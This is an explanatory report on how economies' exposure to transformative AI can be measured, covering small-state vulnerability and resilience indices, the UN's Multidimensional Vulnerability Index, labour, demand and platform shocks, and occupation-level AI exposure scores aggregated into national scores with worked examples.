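# Which Economies Are Most Exposed to Transformative AI, and How Exposure Can Be Measured

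## Exposure, vulnerability and resilience: the basic ideas

A country's economic exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of its work or income that AI could affect. Two groups of researchers have tools for measuring it, though they use the word "exposure" differently. Economists who study small states combine statistics on trade and government into indices of how much events abroad, such as a recession or a jump in the price of fuel, can harm a country. Labour economists estimate how much of each occupation AI could do and add up the results across a country's workforce.

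### Transformative AI and why it crosses borders

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, has used the term in this sense since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser argues that readers tend to underestimate the size of such a change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they jumped much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

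Other authors set different thresholds for transformative AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set theirs at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If productivity has been growing by 1% a year, it would have to grow by 3% to 5%, and would double in 14 to 23 years instead of 70. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people do. This test is stricter because an economy could pass the growth test while people still did much of the work.

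Mainstream forecasts fall well short of either test. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. The OECD working paper *AI meets trade* puts the boost to growth in income per person at 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. These forecasts assume that firms take up AI gradually. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that leaders of AI companies expect systems that match human thinking within years. In the same volume, the economist Ben Jones cautions that the gains from even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to use the results.

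AI can affect a country that neither builds it nor uses much of it. If firms in rich countries start to do their bookkeeping with AI, the price of bookkeeping falls everywhere, and a country that exports bookkeeping earns less. Ordinary technical progress often lets a country export more, but *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) argues that a labour-saving technology that arrives everywhere at once can cut the value of exports that depend on cheap labour.

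Their model also includes a way for AI to make a small economy poorer that doesn't depend on exports. Firms there rent AI from a foreign supplier. If a clerk earns $10,000 a year and an AI service does the same work for $9,000, the employer saves $1,000 by switching. But the $9,000 fee leaves the country, whereas the wage stayed in it. Unless the clerk finds other work that produces at least $9,000 a year, the country as a whole is poorer. A supplier with little competition can charge almost as much as the wage. The loss therefore depends on how well other industries can employ displaced workers, which is partly a matter of policy.

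AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, applies the point to the future of poor countries. A garment worker who earns $3 a day competes with an American who earns $150, and that gap has drawn factories, and later call centres, to poorer countries. If AI does the work, the gap no longer attracts employers. The commentary acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence from manufacturing, so this part of the case is a forecast. In *AI meets trade*, however, countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit from cheaper imports made with it, although they risk losing ground in the industries where AI matters most.

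### Two countries with the same office work

Imagine two countries, A and B, each with a million workers, 400,000 of whom work in offices. Measured by office jobs, both have an exposure of 40% of the workforce. Now suppose AI lets employers in both countries do the same work with a quarter fewer office staff, so 100,000 people lose their jobs in each.

In country A, the offices belong to banks, factories, hospitals and shipping firms, and no industry brings in more than 15% of export earnings. The government has savings and can pay for benefits and retraining while displaced workers find jobs with other employers. In country B, most of the offices are call centres and bookkeeping firms with foreign clients, and they bring in 65% of export earnings. When the clients leave, B loses both the wages and the foreign currency it uses to buy food and fuel. Its government has saved only enough to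 pay for two months of imports.

*Exposure* is how much of an economy's work or income AI could affect, for better or worse. A and B are equally exposed. *Vulnerability* is the risk that an outside shock harms an economy because of features that the economy cannot quickly change. B is more vulnerable because it depends on one industry. *Resilience* is the ability to withstand a shock or recover from it, and A is more resilient because of its savings. A country can become more resilient without becoming less vulnerable, as B would if it acquired a large reserve fund.

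Income is a poor guide to exposure, vulnerability or resilience. In *Small States and the Vulnerability Resilience Framework*, Briguglio and Moncada (2022) recall a 1985 conference at which a speaker showed that small states had, on average, higher incomes per person than large ones, and concluded that there was no need to worry about them. Malta, for example, earned more per person than India, but it depended far more on foreign buyers and had to import most of its oil, wood, textiles and metal.

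Economists disagree about what counts as resilience. Briguglio and Moncada count only what policy creates, such as sound public finances and good government. A panel that the United Nations (2023) set up to design a vulnerability index counts what a country inherits, such as its infrastructure and its people's schooling, and excludes recent policy. The choice matters for aid because a low score on Briguglio and Moncada's measure points to something a government can fix, while a low score on the UN panel's supports a claim for outside help.

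"Exposure" means different things in different fields. Writers on small states usually mean exposure to adverse shocks, so more exposure is always worse. Labour economists count any job that AI could change, including jobs in which it makes the worker more productive. By their measure, the richest countries are the most exposed. Georgieva cites IMF research that finds about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed, and about 60% in advanced economies. Those countries are also the best placed to benefit, with digital infrastructure that scores three times as high as that of low-income countries on the IMF's index of readiness for AI.

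Among American workers, too, exposure and capacity to adapt tend to rise together, according to a study by Manning and Aguirre that Agrawal and colleagues summarise. Manning and Aguirre scored the two separately and also found 7.2 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who combined high exposure with little capacity to adapt. A score for exposure alone would have grouped these workers with professionals who are better able to adapt.

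### Labour, demand and platform shocks

AI can reach an economy through its workers, its foreign customers or its suppliers.

A *labour shock* is a change in demand for a country's workers because AI can do their tasks or makes them more productive. IMF researchers found an early case in Asia and the Pacific. Georgieva reports that employers' demand there fell by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for workers who can use AI grew. She sees no apparent effect yet on the job market as a whole, so the evidence so far supports a shift in whom employers want rather than a general loss of work.

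A *demand shock* is a change in what foreigners buy from a country, or in what its migrants send home, because AI changes their spending or earnings. Many people expected the Philippines to suffer one first. Its outsourcing industry, which answers calls and processes paperwork for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in US$40 billion, or roughly $21,000 per worker. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the columnist J.C. Punongbayan wrote in November that the industry was still adding jobs, though he worried about openings for beginners. The country's high exposure has not yet led to a net loss of jobs in the industry. Demand shocks can also help an economy. AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, raised its forecast of the region's growth in 2026 partly because of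 strong AI-related demand.

A *platform shock* is harm from a change in the price, terms or availability of AI services that a country buys from a few foreign suppliers. Most economies in AMRO's region get the most capable AI from such suppliers as a recurring service, according to *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026). On June 12, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that it would shut off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Foreign businesses that had built services on these models lost access to them, and their own governments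 had no part in the decision.

Protection against one shock can increase the risk of another. A country that adopts AI quickly is more likely to keep its export customers, but it also has more to lose if a foreign AI supplier raises prices or withdraws.

### Shocks and stressors

The UN panel defines a *shock* as an outside event that has a large and unexpected impact on a country, such as a pandemic or a collapse in the price of its main export. A *stressor* is a pressure that wears a country down, usually with no clear beginning or end, such as a rising sea. The cut-off in June, which took effect at once, was a shock, while the loss of entry-level work in call centres, which may take a decade if it comes, would be a stressor. The distinction is not sharp, since the panel also lists droughts and the 2008 financial crisis as slow-onset shocks.

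Much of what people call an AI shock would be a stressor by this definition, and the two need different defences. Savings can carry a country through a shock such as three months without a software service. But if an export industry shrinks a little every year and its customers do not return, the savings run out, so the country needs new industries and workers with the skills to staff them.

### Tasks, occupations and indices

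Researchers who score jobs for exposure to AI begin with the *task*, a single piece of work such as answering a billing question or checking an invoice, because AI may do some parts of a job well and others badly. An *occupation* is a group of jobs with similar main tasks.

To compare countries, researchers need the same list of occupations everywhere. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Its current version dates from 2008 and has 436 narrow groups, each with a four-digit code whose digits run from broad to narrow. Code 4 covers clerical support workers, 42 covers customer service clerks, 422 covers clerks who give information to clients, and 4222 covers those who do so in a contact centre. With these codes, a researcher can give an occupation one score and then count how many people hold it in Kenya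 or in Chile. Some statistical offices publish only the first one or two digits, which puts call-centre staff and bank tellers in the same group.

A *composite index* combines several statistics, or indicators, into one number. The best-known indices of national vulnerability, Lino Briguglio's Economic Vulnerability Index and the UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, are both of this type. The indicators come in different units, so researchers first put them on a common scale. The usual method is *min-max rescaling*:

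score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the group. The country with the lowest value scores 0, the one with the highest scores 1, and the others fall in between. When a high value is desirable, as with savings, researchers subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score always means more cause for concern.

Add a third invented country, C, to A and B. The table gives each raw value with its score in brackets.

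| Country | Workers in office jobs | Export earnings from the largest industry | Months of imports that savings would cover | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (1) | 15% (0) | 12 (0) | 0.33 |
| B | 40% (1) | 65% (1) | 2 (1) | 1.00 |
| C | 20% (0) | 40% (0.5) | 7 (0.5) | 0.33 |

C's export score is (40 − 15) / (65 − 15) = 0.5. With equal weights, the last column is the average of the three scores.

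A country that scores 0 can still be exposed. A fifth of C's workers work in offices, and C scores 0 only because A and B have larger shares. Scores also depend on which countries are in the group. If a fourth country joined with 95% of its export earnings from one industry, B's score on that indicator would drop from 1 to 0.63 without any change in B. To limit the effect of such extremes, the UN panel gives outliers a score of 0 or 1. It defines an outlier as a value that lies outside the middle half of countries by more than one and a half times the spread of that half.

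The weights matter most in the middle of the ranking. A and C tie at 0.33, but A's score comes entirely from office jobs and C's from exports and savings. Doubling the weight on exports puts C ahead, 0.38 to 0.25, while doubling the weight on office jobs puts A ahead, 0.50 to 0.25. B scores 1.00 under all of these weights. The UN panel chose equal weights for simplicity and because no theory clearly justified anything else, which is the usual defence. It rejected the plain average on the ground that a low risk of one kind does not cancel a high risk of another. Instead, it squares the scores, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that high scores count for more. This method gives A 0.58 and C 0.41.

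## How small-state vulnerability indices work

Malta and Singapore are rich, but both earn much of their income from foreign customers. A recession in Europe or a jump in the price of oil affects them quickly, and neither government can control the cause. Income statistics show how rich they are but not how dependent they are on other economies, so economists began building vulnerability indices in the early 1990s to measure that dependence.

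At a 1985 conference in Malta, a speaker who had drawn a trend line through countries' incomes and populations told the audience not to worry about small states. Lino Briguglio, an economist at the University of Malta, and Moncada note that the line's slope came largely from a few countries at either end: China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, which were large and then very poor, and Luxembourg, Malta and Iceland, which were small and well off. In 1991, participants at another conference in Malta resolved to construct an index that could supplement income per person. Briguglio wrote a preliminary study for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and a group of experts discussed it in Geneva in 1992.

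The index ranked Singapore among the most vulnerable countries in the world, although it was also one of the most successful. Briguglio named this the "Singapore paradox" in 2004 and argued that a country that cannot avoid shocks may still be governed well enough to withstand them. Testing this required a separate measure of resilience. *Updating and augmenting the economic vulnerability index* (Briguglio and Galea, 2003) compared 117 countries before such a measure existed, so it used income per person as a stand-in. It rescaled income so that the poorest country scored 1 and the richest 0, then averaged this with the vulnerability score. Singapore scored 0.743 for vulnerability and 0.528 for income, an average of 0.635, and dropped from 7th place to 54th. Malta dropped from 5th to 17th.

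This method is circular, because resilience measured by income cannot also explain why Singapore has a high income. Briguglio and his colleagues later built a resilience index that leaves income out.

### The Economic Vulnerability Index

Briguglio and Moncada's Economic Vulnerability Index (EVI) covers 177 countries and has four parts, each with a quarter of the weight.

*Trade openness* is a country's exports plus imports of goods and services relative to its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. Small countries usually score high because their firms have too few customers at home to grow without exporting, and because the countries make too few kinds of goods to do without imports.

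*Export concentration* is the share of exports that comes from the three largest categories. A country that exports mostly oil and tourism has little other export income when oil prices fall and fewer tourists come.

*Dependence on strategic imports* is the value of imported food and fuel relative to GDP. Households cannot cut back much on either when prices rise.

*Exposure to natural hazards* is the economic damage from disasters relative to GDP. Briguglio and Moncada measure it from 1980 to 2019, since disasters do not strike every year. The other three parts are averages for 2009 to 2019, which smooths out booms and recessions.

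The components overlap. Imported oil, for example, raises a country's score for both openness and strategic imports, so food and fuel imports affect the result more than the equal weights imply.

Anyone reproducing the scores will also find a misprint in the 2022 paper's min-max formula, which has a minus sign where the division belongs. For the exports of the invented country C, the misprinted formula gives 25 − 50 = −25 instead of 25 / 50 = 0.5. Briguglio and Galea give the correct formula.

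The published scores run from exactly 0 for Uzbekistan to 1 for the Maldives. An average of four parts would reach both limits only if one country had the lowest value on all four and another had the highest on all four. That is unlikely, so Briguglio and Moncada appear to have rescaled the averages a second time.

The United States scores 0.052, India 0.321, the Philippines 0.531, Malta 0.797 and Singapore 0.873, the eighth highest. Scores fall as population rises, and small islands have the highest. The main argument for having the index is that its scores show no correlation with income per person, because this means it contains information that income does not.

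Researchers have long found that smaller countries score as more vulnerable. In 2003, countries with fewer than a million people averaged 0.492, compared with 0.089 for those with more than 200 million. When Briguglio and Galea raised the weight on openness to 40% and gave each of the other components 20%, the results hardly changed. Their version also used transport costs instead of natural hazards, and food alone instead of food and fuel. The finding is robust, but it follows partly from the index's design, because Briguglio chose features that come with being small.

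### The Multidimensional Resilience Index

The Multidimensional Resilience Index (MRI) also has four parts, one for each kind of governance. Briguglio and Moncada measure governance by its results, such as life expectancy, rather than by laws or budgets.

| Kind of governance | Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Government debt relative to GDP | 6.25% |
| Economic | Current-account balance relative to GDP | 6.25% |
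| Economic | Business freedom | 12.5% |
| Political | Rule of law | 25% |
| Social | Expected years of schooling | 6.25% |
| Social | Average years of schooling | 6.25% |
| Social | Life expectancy at birth | 12.5% |
| Environmental | Unsafe drinking water | 12.5% |
| Environmental | Unsafe sanitation | 12.5% |

The index includes government debt and the current account, which is the balance of a country's trade and income payments with the rest of the world, because a government that already owes a great deal, or a country that spends more abroad than it earns, has trouble finding money in an emergency. Business freedom, taken from the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom, represents how easily firms and workers can move to new activities after a shock. To balance this, Briguglio and Moncada add the World Bank's rule-of-law score, because they think markets need a competent state.

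An indicator's weight depends on how many indicators are in its part of the index. Rule of law is the only political indicator, so it counts four times as much as government debt. Savings, which distinguished the invented countries A and B, are included only indirectly, through debt and the current account. No indicator covers unemployment benefits or retraining.

The MRI has little correlation with population but rises clearly with income per person. Finland, Norway and Sweden are at the top and the Central African Republic is at the bottom. Briguglio and Moncada interpret the correlation with income as support for their hypothesis that well-governed countries succeed. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the index's weight goes to schooling, life expectancy, clean water and sanitation, all of which rich countries can pay for. The correlation would appear whether good government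 made countries rich or wealth paid for the things used in the index to measure good government.

### Four quadrants

Briguglio and Moncada plot each country by its two scores and divide the chart into quadrants at 0.5 on each axis.

| Category | Vulnerability (EVI) | Resilience (MRI) | Countries | Of which SIDS | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made | High | High | 23 | 14 | Singapore, Malta, Ireland |
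| Worst-case | High | Low | 42 | 13 | Maldives, Haiti, Philippines |
| Prodigal-son | Low | Low | 68 | 5 | India, Brazil, Chad |
| Best-case | Low | High | 44 | 1 | United States, Germany, Finland |

Of the 33 small island developing states (SIDS) with enough data, 27 score high on vulnerability, and they split almost evenly between the self-made and worst-case groups. These similarly vulnerable countries have very different records on schooling, law and debt, so being a small island does not determine how well a country does on them. Briguglio and Moncada conclude that a country can do little about its vulnerability but can raise its resilience with better policy.

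Small states ask donors for help because the cost of a central bank or a court system does not shrink in proportion to the population, so each citizen of a small island pays more for the same quality of government. Many of these islands earn too much per person to qualify for cheap loans.

The name "prodigal son" suggests a country that wasted its advantages. That is harsh on Chad or the Central African Republic, and 44 of the 68 countries in the group are in the World Bank's two lowest income classes.

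The 0.5 cutoff between categories also calls for caution, because it is only the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. Twenty-nine countries have vulnerability scores within 0.05 of it. One is China, which at 0.516 falls in the same worst-case group as Haiti at 0.821. Seychelles counts as self-made with a resilience score of 0.508. Tunisia's resilience score of 0.507 should make it a best-case country, but Briguglio and Moncada list it as a prodigal son. Their summary table also swaps the "high" and "low" resilience labels of the two low-vulnerability groups. These errors change little, but anyone who uses the categories should check the underlying scores.

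### The UN's index

A United Nations panel, whose twelve members included Briguglio, designed the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI) to give lenders a number they could use alongside income. Poor countries can get concessional loans, which have below-market rates, but eligibility depends mainly on income per person. Small islands with middling incomes have long argued that this excludes them.

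The panel left out whatever a government could have changed recently, because a lender cannot reward bad policy. The resulting index has two pillars, structural vulnerability and lack of structural resilience. Each pillar has an economic, an environmental and a social dimension, and each dimension has three concepts. The panel measures these 18 concepts with 26 indicators, 13 in each pillar.

| Pillar | Dimension | Concepts, with the number of indicators for each |
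|---|---|---|
| Structural vulnerability | Economic | Export concentration (1); unstable export earnings (1); dependence on imported food and fuel (1) |
| Structural vulnerability | Environmental | Natural hazards (2); extreme weather (2); pressure on coasts and drylands (2) |
| Structural vulnerability | Social | Epidemics (1); violence in neighbouring countries (2); refugees from abroad (1) |
| Lack of structural resilience | Economic | Distance from world markets (1); small population (1); low investment and a narrow range of industries (2) |
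| Lack of structural resilience | Environmental | Scarce fresh water (1); scarce cropland (1); low tree cover (1) |
| Lack of structural resilience | Social | Many dependants and crowding (2); poor sanitation, child mortality and little schooling (3); few women in parliament (1) |

Data availability decided some of these choices. The panel dropped any indicator with gaps for more than 10% of developing countries. It had wanted to measure gender equality by how many girls and boys finish secondary school, but 31 countries had no figures, so it used women's share of parliamentary seats, which it acknowledged was not the best indicator. Despite objections from several governments, it left out debt because most debt reflects policy, and the one measure outside a country's control, the interest rate it pays abroad, had unreliable data.

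Scores run from 0 to 100. At every layer, from indicators up to pillars, the panel combines them by the method described earlier, the quadratic mean:

M = √[(V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₙ²) / n]

V₁ to Vₙ are the n scores being combined. The formula matters most for countries with one severe problem. Kiribati scores 97.4 for low-lying coast and 0 for drylands, which gives a plain average of 48.7 but a quadratic mean of 68.9.

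The Philippines' score illustrates the full calculation. The country scores 59.9 for export concentration, 25.4 for unstable earnings and 22.7 for imported food and fuel. The squares of these scores are 3,588, 645 and 515, which average 1,583, and the square root of that average gives an economic score of 39.8. Combining this in the same way with the environmental score of 57.0 and the social score of 12.2 gives 40.8 for the vulnerability pillar. Combining that with the lack of resilience score of 46.3 gives a final score of 43.6. This is well below the developing-country average of 52.9, which means that the Philippines is less vulnerable than most developing countries.

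The EVI, by contrast, placed the Philippines among the vulnerable countries. Much of the difference comes from the low weight of trade in the UN's MVI. Export concentration makes up a quarter of the EVI, but it is one of eighteen concepts in the MVI, or about 6% of the total before the squaring. The MVI does not include trade openness.

Singapore's result changes even more. Its resilience score on the MRI is 0.928, among the highest in the world. On the MVI, its score for lack of resilience is 62.5, worse than the average of 55.8. The MRI measures how well a country is governed, and Singapore is governed well. The MVI includes farmland and fresh water per person and population density, all of which count against a city-state. Malta has no MVI score because the UN does not classify it as a developing country.

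### One category for call centres, software and banks

Like the EVI, the MVI measures export concentration as the share of exports in the three largest categories. Goods are divided into several categories, such as food, fuels and machinery, but services into only three: transport, travel and "other services". The last of these includes call centres, software, banking, insurance and accounting.

Two countries could each earn 60% of their export income from "other services", 15% from machinery, 10% from tourism, 8% from food and 7% from fuel. Their three largest categories would add up to 85%, and their scores would be identical. But the 60% might come entirely from call centres in one country, and in equal parts from call centres, software and banking in the other. If foreign clients stopped buying call-centre services, the first country would lose 60% of its export income and the second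 would lose 20%.

The same grouping hides change over time. If a country moved from data entry into engineering design, its score would not change, because both count as "other services". A country can also look well diversified even with a large industry of this kind. India, one of the biggest exporters of software and outsourced office work, scores only 24.1 out of 100 for export concentration.

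UNCTAD's concentration index covered only goods. Briguglio added services in 1997 because tourism or finance could dominate an island's exports as much as a crop could. Three categories were enough for that purpose, but an index for AI would have to split the last one.

A related problem affects the MVI's measure of how many industries a country has. The measure divides the economy into eight sectors, among them agriculture, construction and manufacturing, and puts the rest, including finance and business services, into "other activities".

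### Objections to the indices

Some economists think that successful islands refute the idea of small-state vulnerability. Briguglio and Moncada cite Armstrong and Read, who found no correlation between vulnerability and economic growth, and Baldacchino and Bertram, who see the success of small states as evidence of their strength. If Malta and Singapore have done so well despite being among the most vulnerable countries, perhaps "vulnerability" is the wrong word for what the EVI measures.

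Briguglio and Moncada reply that the EVI measures exposure to harm and was never meant to predict prosperity, which also depends on policy. The distinction is sound, but it can be used to explain away any outcome, since a vulnerable country's success can always be attributed to resilience. A proper test would compare countries with similar resilience and check whether the more vulnerable ones do worse, for instance by losing more during a crisis.

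Policy may not be the only reason some islands succeeded. Briguglio and Galea list "props" that helped them: preferential access to foreign markets, generous terms to attract foreign investors, and aid from former colonial powers. They think the islands used these props well, but a poor island today cannot expect Malta's results from copying its policies if the props are no longer available.

Another objection is that openness is a choice. Governments set tariffs and sign trade agreements, so a high score might reflect a successful strategy rather than an inherited weakness. Briguglio and Moncada answer that a country with few customers at home has to export and a country with few resources has to import. They accept that trade can be a source of strength but say it still exposes a country to foreign shocks. According to the abstract of *Economic vulnerability and resilience of small states*,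 openness is a key source of the swings in small states' output and has also contributed to their comparatively strong growth.

The UN panel avoided the argument over openness by leaving it out and measuring how far a country's export earnings have deviated from their 20-year trend. Briguglio and Moncada object to such indicators because instability is an effect of vulnerability, not its cause. Their objection is strong in the case of AI, because an export industry that has grown steadily for 20 years will have a low instability score until the year its customers leave. A measure of openness would at least show how much the country could lose.

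The MVI has also produced some odd rankings. *Assessing vulnerability to prevent crises*, an SDG Action article that draws on work by the French development research foundation FERDI, notes that Nepal ranks as less vulnerable than India, even though Nepal is small, poor, landlocked and prone to earthquakes. The article attributes this to the design of the resilience pillar. The panel divided resilience into economic, environmental and social parts to mirror the vulnerability pillar, but the things that help a country recover, mainly infrastructure and education, are much the same whatever the shock.

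The published scores support this and also show a second cause. Nepal scores higher than India on structural vulnerability, as expected (43.6 against 31.2), but India scores higher on lack of resilience (57.1 against 47.7). The quadratic mean of the two pillars is slightly higher for India (46.0) than for Nepal (45.7), whereas a plain average would be higher for Nepal (45.7 against 44.2). Squaring raises India's result more because its pillar scores are further apart.

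A difference of 0.3 points is effectively a tie, since scores for developing countries have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. *Assessing vulnerability* adds that the rankings of groups of countries have drawn little criticism. SIDS average 56.6 and the least developed countries 55.6, against 52.9 for all developing countries. The index is more trustworthy for showing that small islands as a group are unusually vulnerable than for ranking one neighbour above another.

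*Economic vulnerability and resilience of small states* argues that an overall index is of little use beyond proving that small developing states are more vulnerable on average, and that researchers should instead study what exposes each country to each type of shock. On the MVI, for example, Singapore and Bangladesh have the same score, 52.4, but no sensible policy would suit both.

The UN panel responded by publishing the scores for every indicator alongside the total and proposing that countries write their own voluntary Vulnerability and Resilience Country Profiles. These could cover what the index leaves out, including debt, the quality of institutions and progress with digital technology. A lender comparing 142 countries still needs a common measure, and a rough total may serve that purpose better than income alone. The separate indicators are a better place to start for a government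 that wants to know what AI might do to its economy, since it doesn't need to compare countries this way.

### The 2024 resolution and the proposals since

The UN General Assembly adopted the MVI on 13 August 2024 without a vote. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, the resolution makes use of the index voluntary and says nobody should use it to limit a developing country's access to aid. Development banks may treat it as a complement to their existing rules. The United States stressed that these banks make their own decisions. Colombia's delegate said the index would not reflect his country's vulnerability because it covers only external causes.

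The United Nations' *Final text MVI Resolution* (2024) notes that small island developing states (SIDS) first proposed the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI), but that it aims to cover all developing countries. Seychelles, one of the index's strongest supporters, scores 54.5, only a little above the median of 52.8, although its EVI is the fifth highest in the world. Lenders have been slow to act on the index. allAfrica's *The Price of a Narrow Metric* (2026) reports that the president of Seychelles, Patrick Herminie, was still asking the UN for "effective implementation" two years after its adoption.

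*Reforming the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index for Small Island Developing States* (Chenna, Krishnaiah and colleagues, February 2026), by student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes adding public health indicators and climate model forecasts to the MVI. For the health proposal, the fellows charted the MVI scores of Caribbean islands against the Global Health Security Index, which measures how ready countries are for epidemics, and found no consistent match. They compared the charts by eye and did not calculate a correlation. A mismatch is also expected, because readiness for epidemics depends largely on policy, which the UN panel deliberately excluded from the MVI.

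Their argument for using climate forecasts is stronger. The MVI's weather indicators use records since 1950 and assume that past trends will continue, so the index may underestimate risks that are growing faster than before. The same problem arises for AI, which has almost no record, and for any other shock without a long one.

Chenna and colleagues also doubt that better indicators would be enough, and suspect that the main obstacle is how development banks are governed, not the quality of the index. At a UN conference on development finance in Seville in 2025, governments again left the use of the index to each lender's discretion. FERDI is working on its own revised version of the index, which it plans to publish every year, according to its *Allocating Flows According to Vulnerabilities*.

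Official changes have to go through an expert panel that the resolution created. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed its 15 members for 2026 to 2030 in January (United Nations, *UN announces new Expert Advisory Panel*, 2026). Under the panel's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), members can recommend technical updates to reflect "new and emerging concepts" of vulnerability and new data, and the UN's Statistical Commission then reviews them.

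## From occupation scores to a national score

Trade statistics put call centres, software and banking in one category, but labour economists can tell them apart because they start from the jobs people hold. They can then calculate a national score by averaging the exposure scores of those jobs across a country's workers. Producing the occupation scores takes more judgement than averaging them, and researchers have done it in several ways.

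### Scoring an occupation

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a widely used score of occupations' exposure to AI in 2021. They linked common uses of AI, such as image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games, to the human abilities they resemble. O\*NET, a US government database of American occupations, records which abilities each job needs and how important and complex they are. An occupation scores high if AI overlaps with the abilities that matter most in it. Gade (2025) cautions in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Malta's Labor Market* that "highly exposed" on this scale means only more exposed than most other occupations. The scale can rank a translator above a roofer, but it doesn't measure how much of the translator's work AI could do.

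*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, scores tasks instead of abilities. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time each O\*NET task takes without lowering the quality. In the usual version of the score, a task gets 1 if a general chatbot could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a job has ten equally long tasks, and two get 1, four get 0.5 and four get 0, the job scores (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4.

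Their main estimate was that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as the foundation of most policy work on AI and jobs.

The middle value of 0.5, given to tasks that need extra software or image recognition, is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. They found 36.2 million with the usual value, 5.5 million if those tasks count for nothing, and 74.1 million if they count in full. All three totals use the same judgements about what AI can do.

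Both scores describe American jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO) published an index in 2025 based on its international list of occupations, ISCO. That list has no detailed breakdown of tasks, so the ILO's researchers turned to Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The ILO researchers had 1,640 workers rate how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed and adjusted the ratings, and the researchers trained a model on the results to predict scores for nearly all of the 3,265 tasks they had listed under the ISCO occupations. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. The index covers 427 of the 436 ISCO occupations, omitting only the armed forces and a few leftover categories.

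The ILO asked people who do the work to rate tasks, while Eloundou and colleagues relied partly on a language model's ratings. But human ratings cover less than a tenth of the Polish tasks, and almost all the scores that researchers use are predictions.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) presents the newest approach, which compares what AI can do with what a job requires. The comparison covers nine areas, including language, memory, creativity, social skills, vision and the handling of objects (Digital Watch, *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*). The smaller the "capability gap" between AI's abilities and a job's requirements, the higher the job's exposure. The OECD designed the measure to be updated. If robots become better at handling objects, the OECD can revise its rating for manipulation and recalculate the gap for every job that involves handling objects.

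### From occupations to a country

Murugan and colleagues combine the ILO's scores with its employment statistics to get a national score:

n = Σ(c × e) / Σc

Here c is the number of workers in an occupation, e is the occupation's exposure score, and Σ means the sum over all occupations. Country D is an invented example with a million workers in three occupations, whose exposure scores are also invented.

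| Occupation | Workers (c) | Score (e) | c × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 500,000 | 0.15 | 75,000 |
| Shop assistants | 300,000 | 0.30 | 90,000 |
| Office clerks | 200,000 | 0.55 | 110,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 275,000 |

D's national score is 275,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.275. Clerks are 20% of its workers but contribute 40% of its exposure. Country E has 100,000 farm workers, 300,000 shop assistants and 600,000 clerks, so its score is (15,000 + 90,000 + 330,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.435. The same AI is available in both countries, and E scores higher only because more of its people work in offices.

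The average does not show how exposure is spread across workers. D would also score 0.275 if all of its workers had jobs with that score, or if AI could do all the work of 27.5% of them and none of the work of the rest. The second case would call for a much larger programme of retraining and benefits.

The formula also counts workers rather than wages. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, whom Murugan and colleagues group together as white-collar workers, hold 14% of the jobs in India but receive 30.4% of the wages. In the United States they hold 61% of the jobs and receive 74.2% of the wages. The American share is more than four times India's by jobs but less than two and a half times by wages. Counting workers therefore understates how much of a poor country's income comes from the work AI affects most.

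### Scores for 141 countries

Luxembourg and Singapore have the highest scores, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. In Luxembourg, 38.7% of the total exposure comes from business and administration jobs, which reflects the size of its financial industry. Singapore's score comes from a similar mix with more managers. In Burundi, subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69.3% of the total because there are so many of them, even though their work is hardly exposed.

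| Country | Score | White-collar share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.37 | 74% |
| United States | 0.32 | 61% |
| India | 0.22 | 14% |
| Mozambique | 0.16 | 5% |
| Burundi | 0.14 | 3% |

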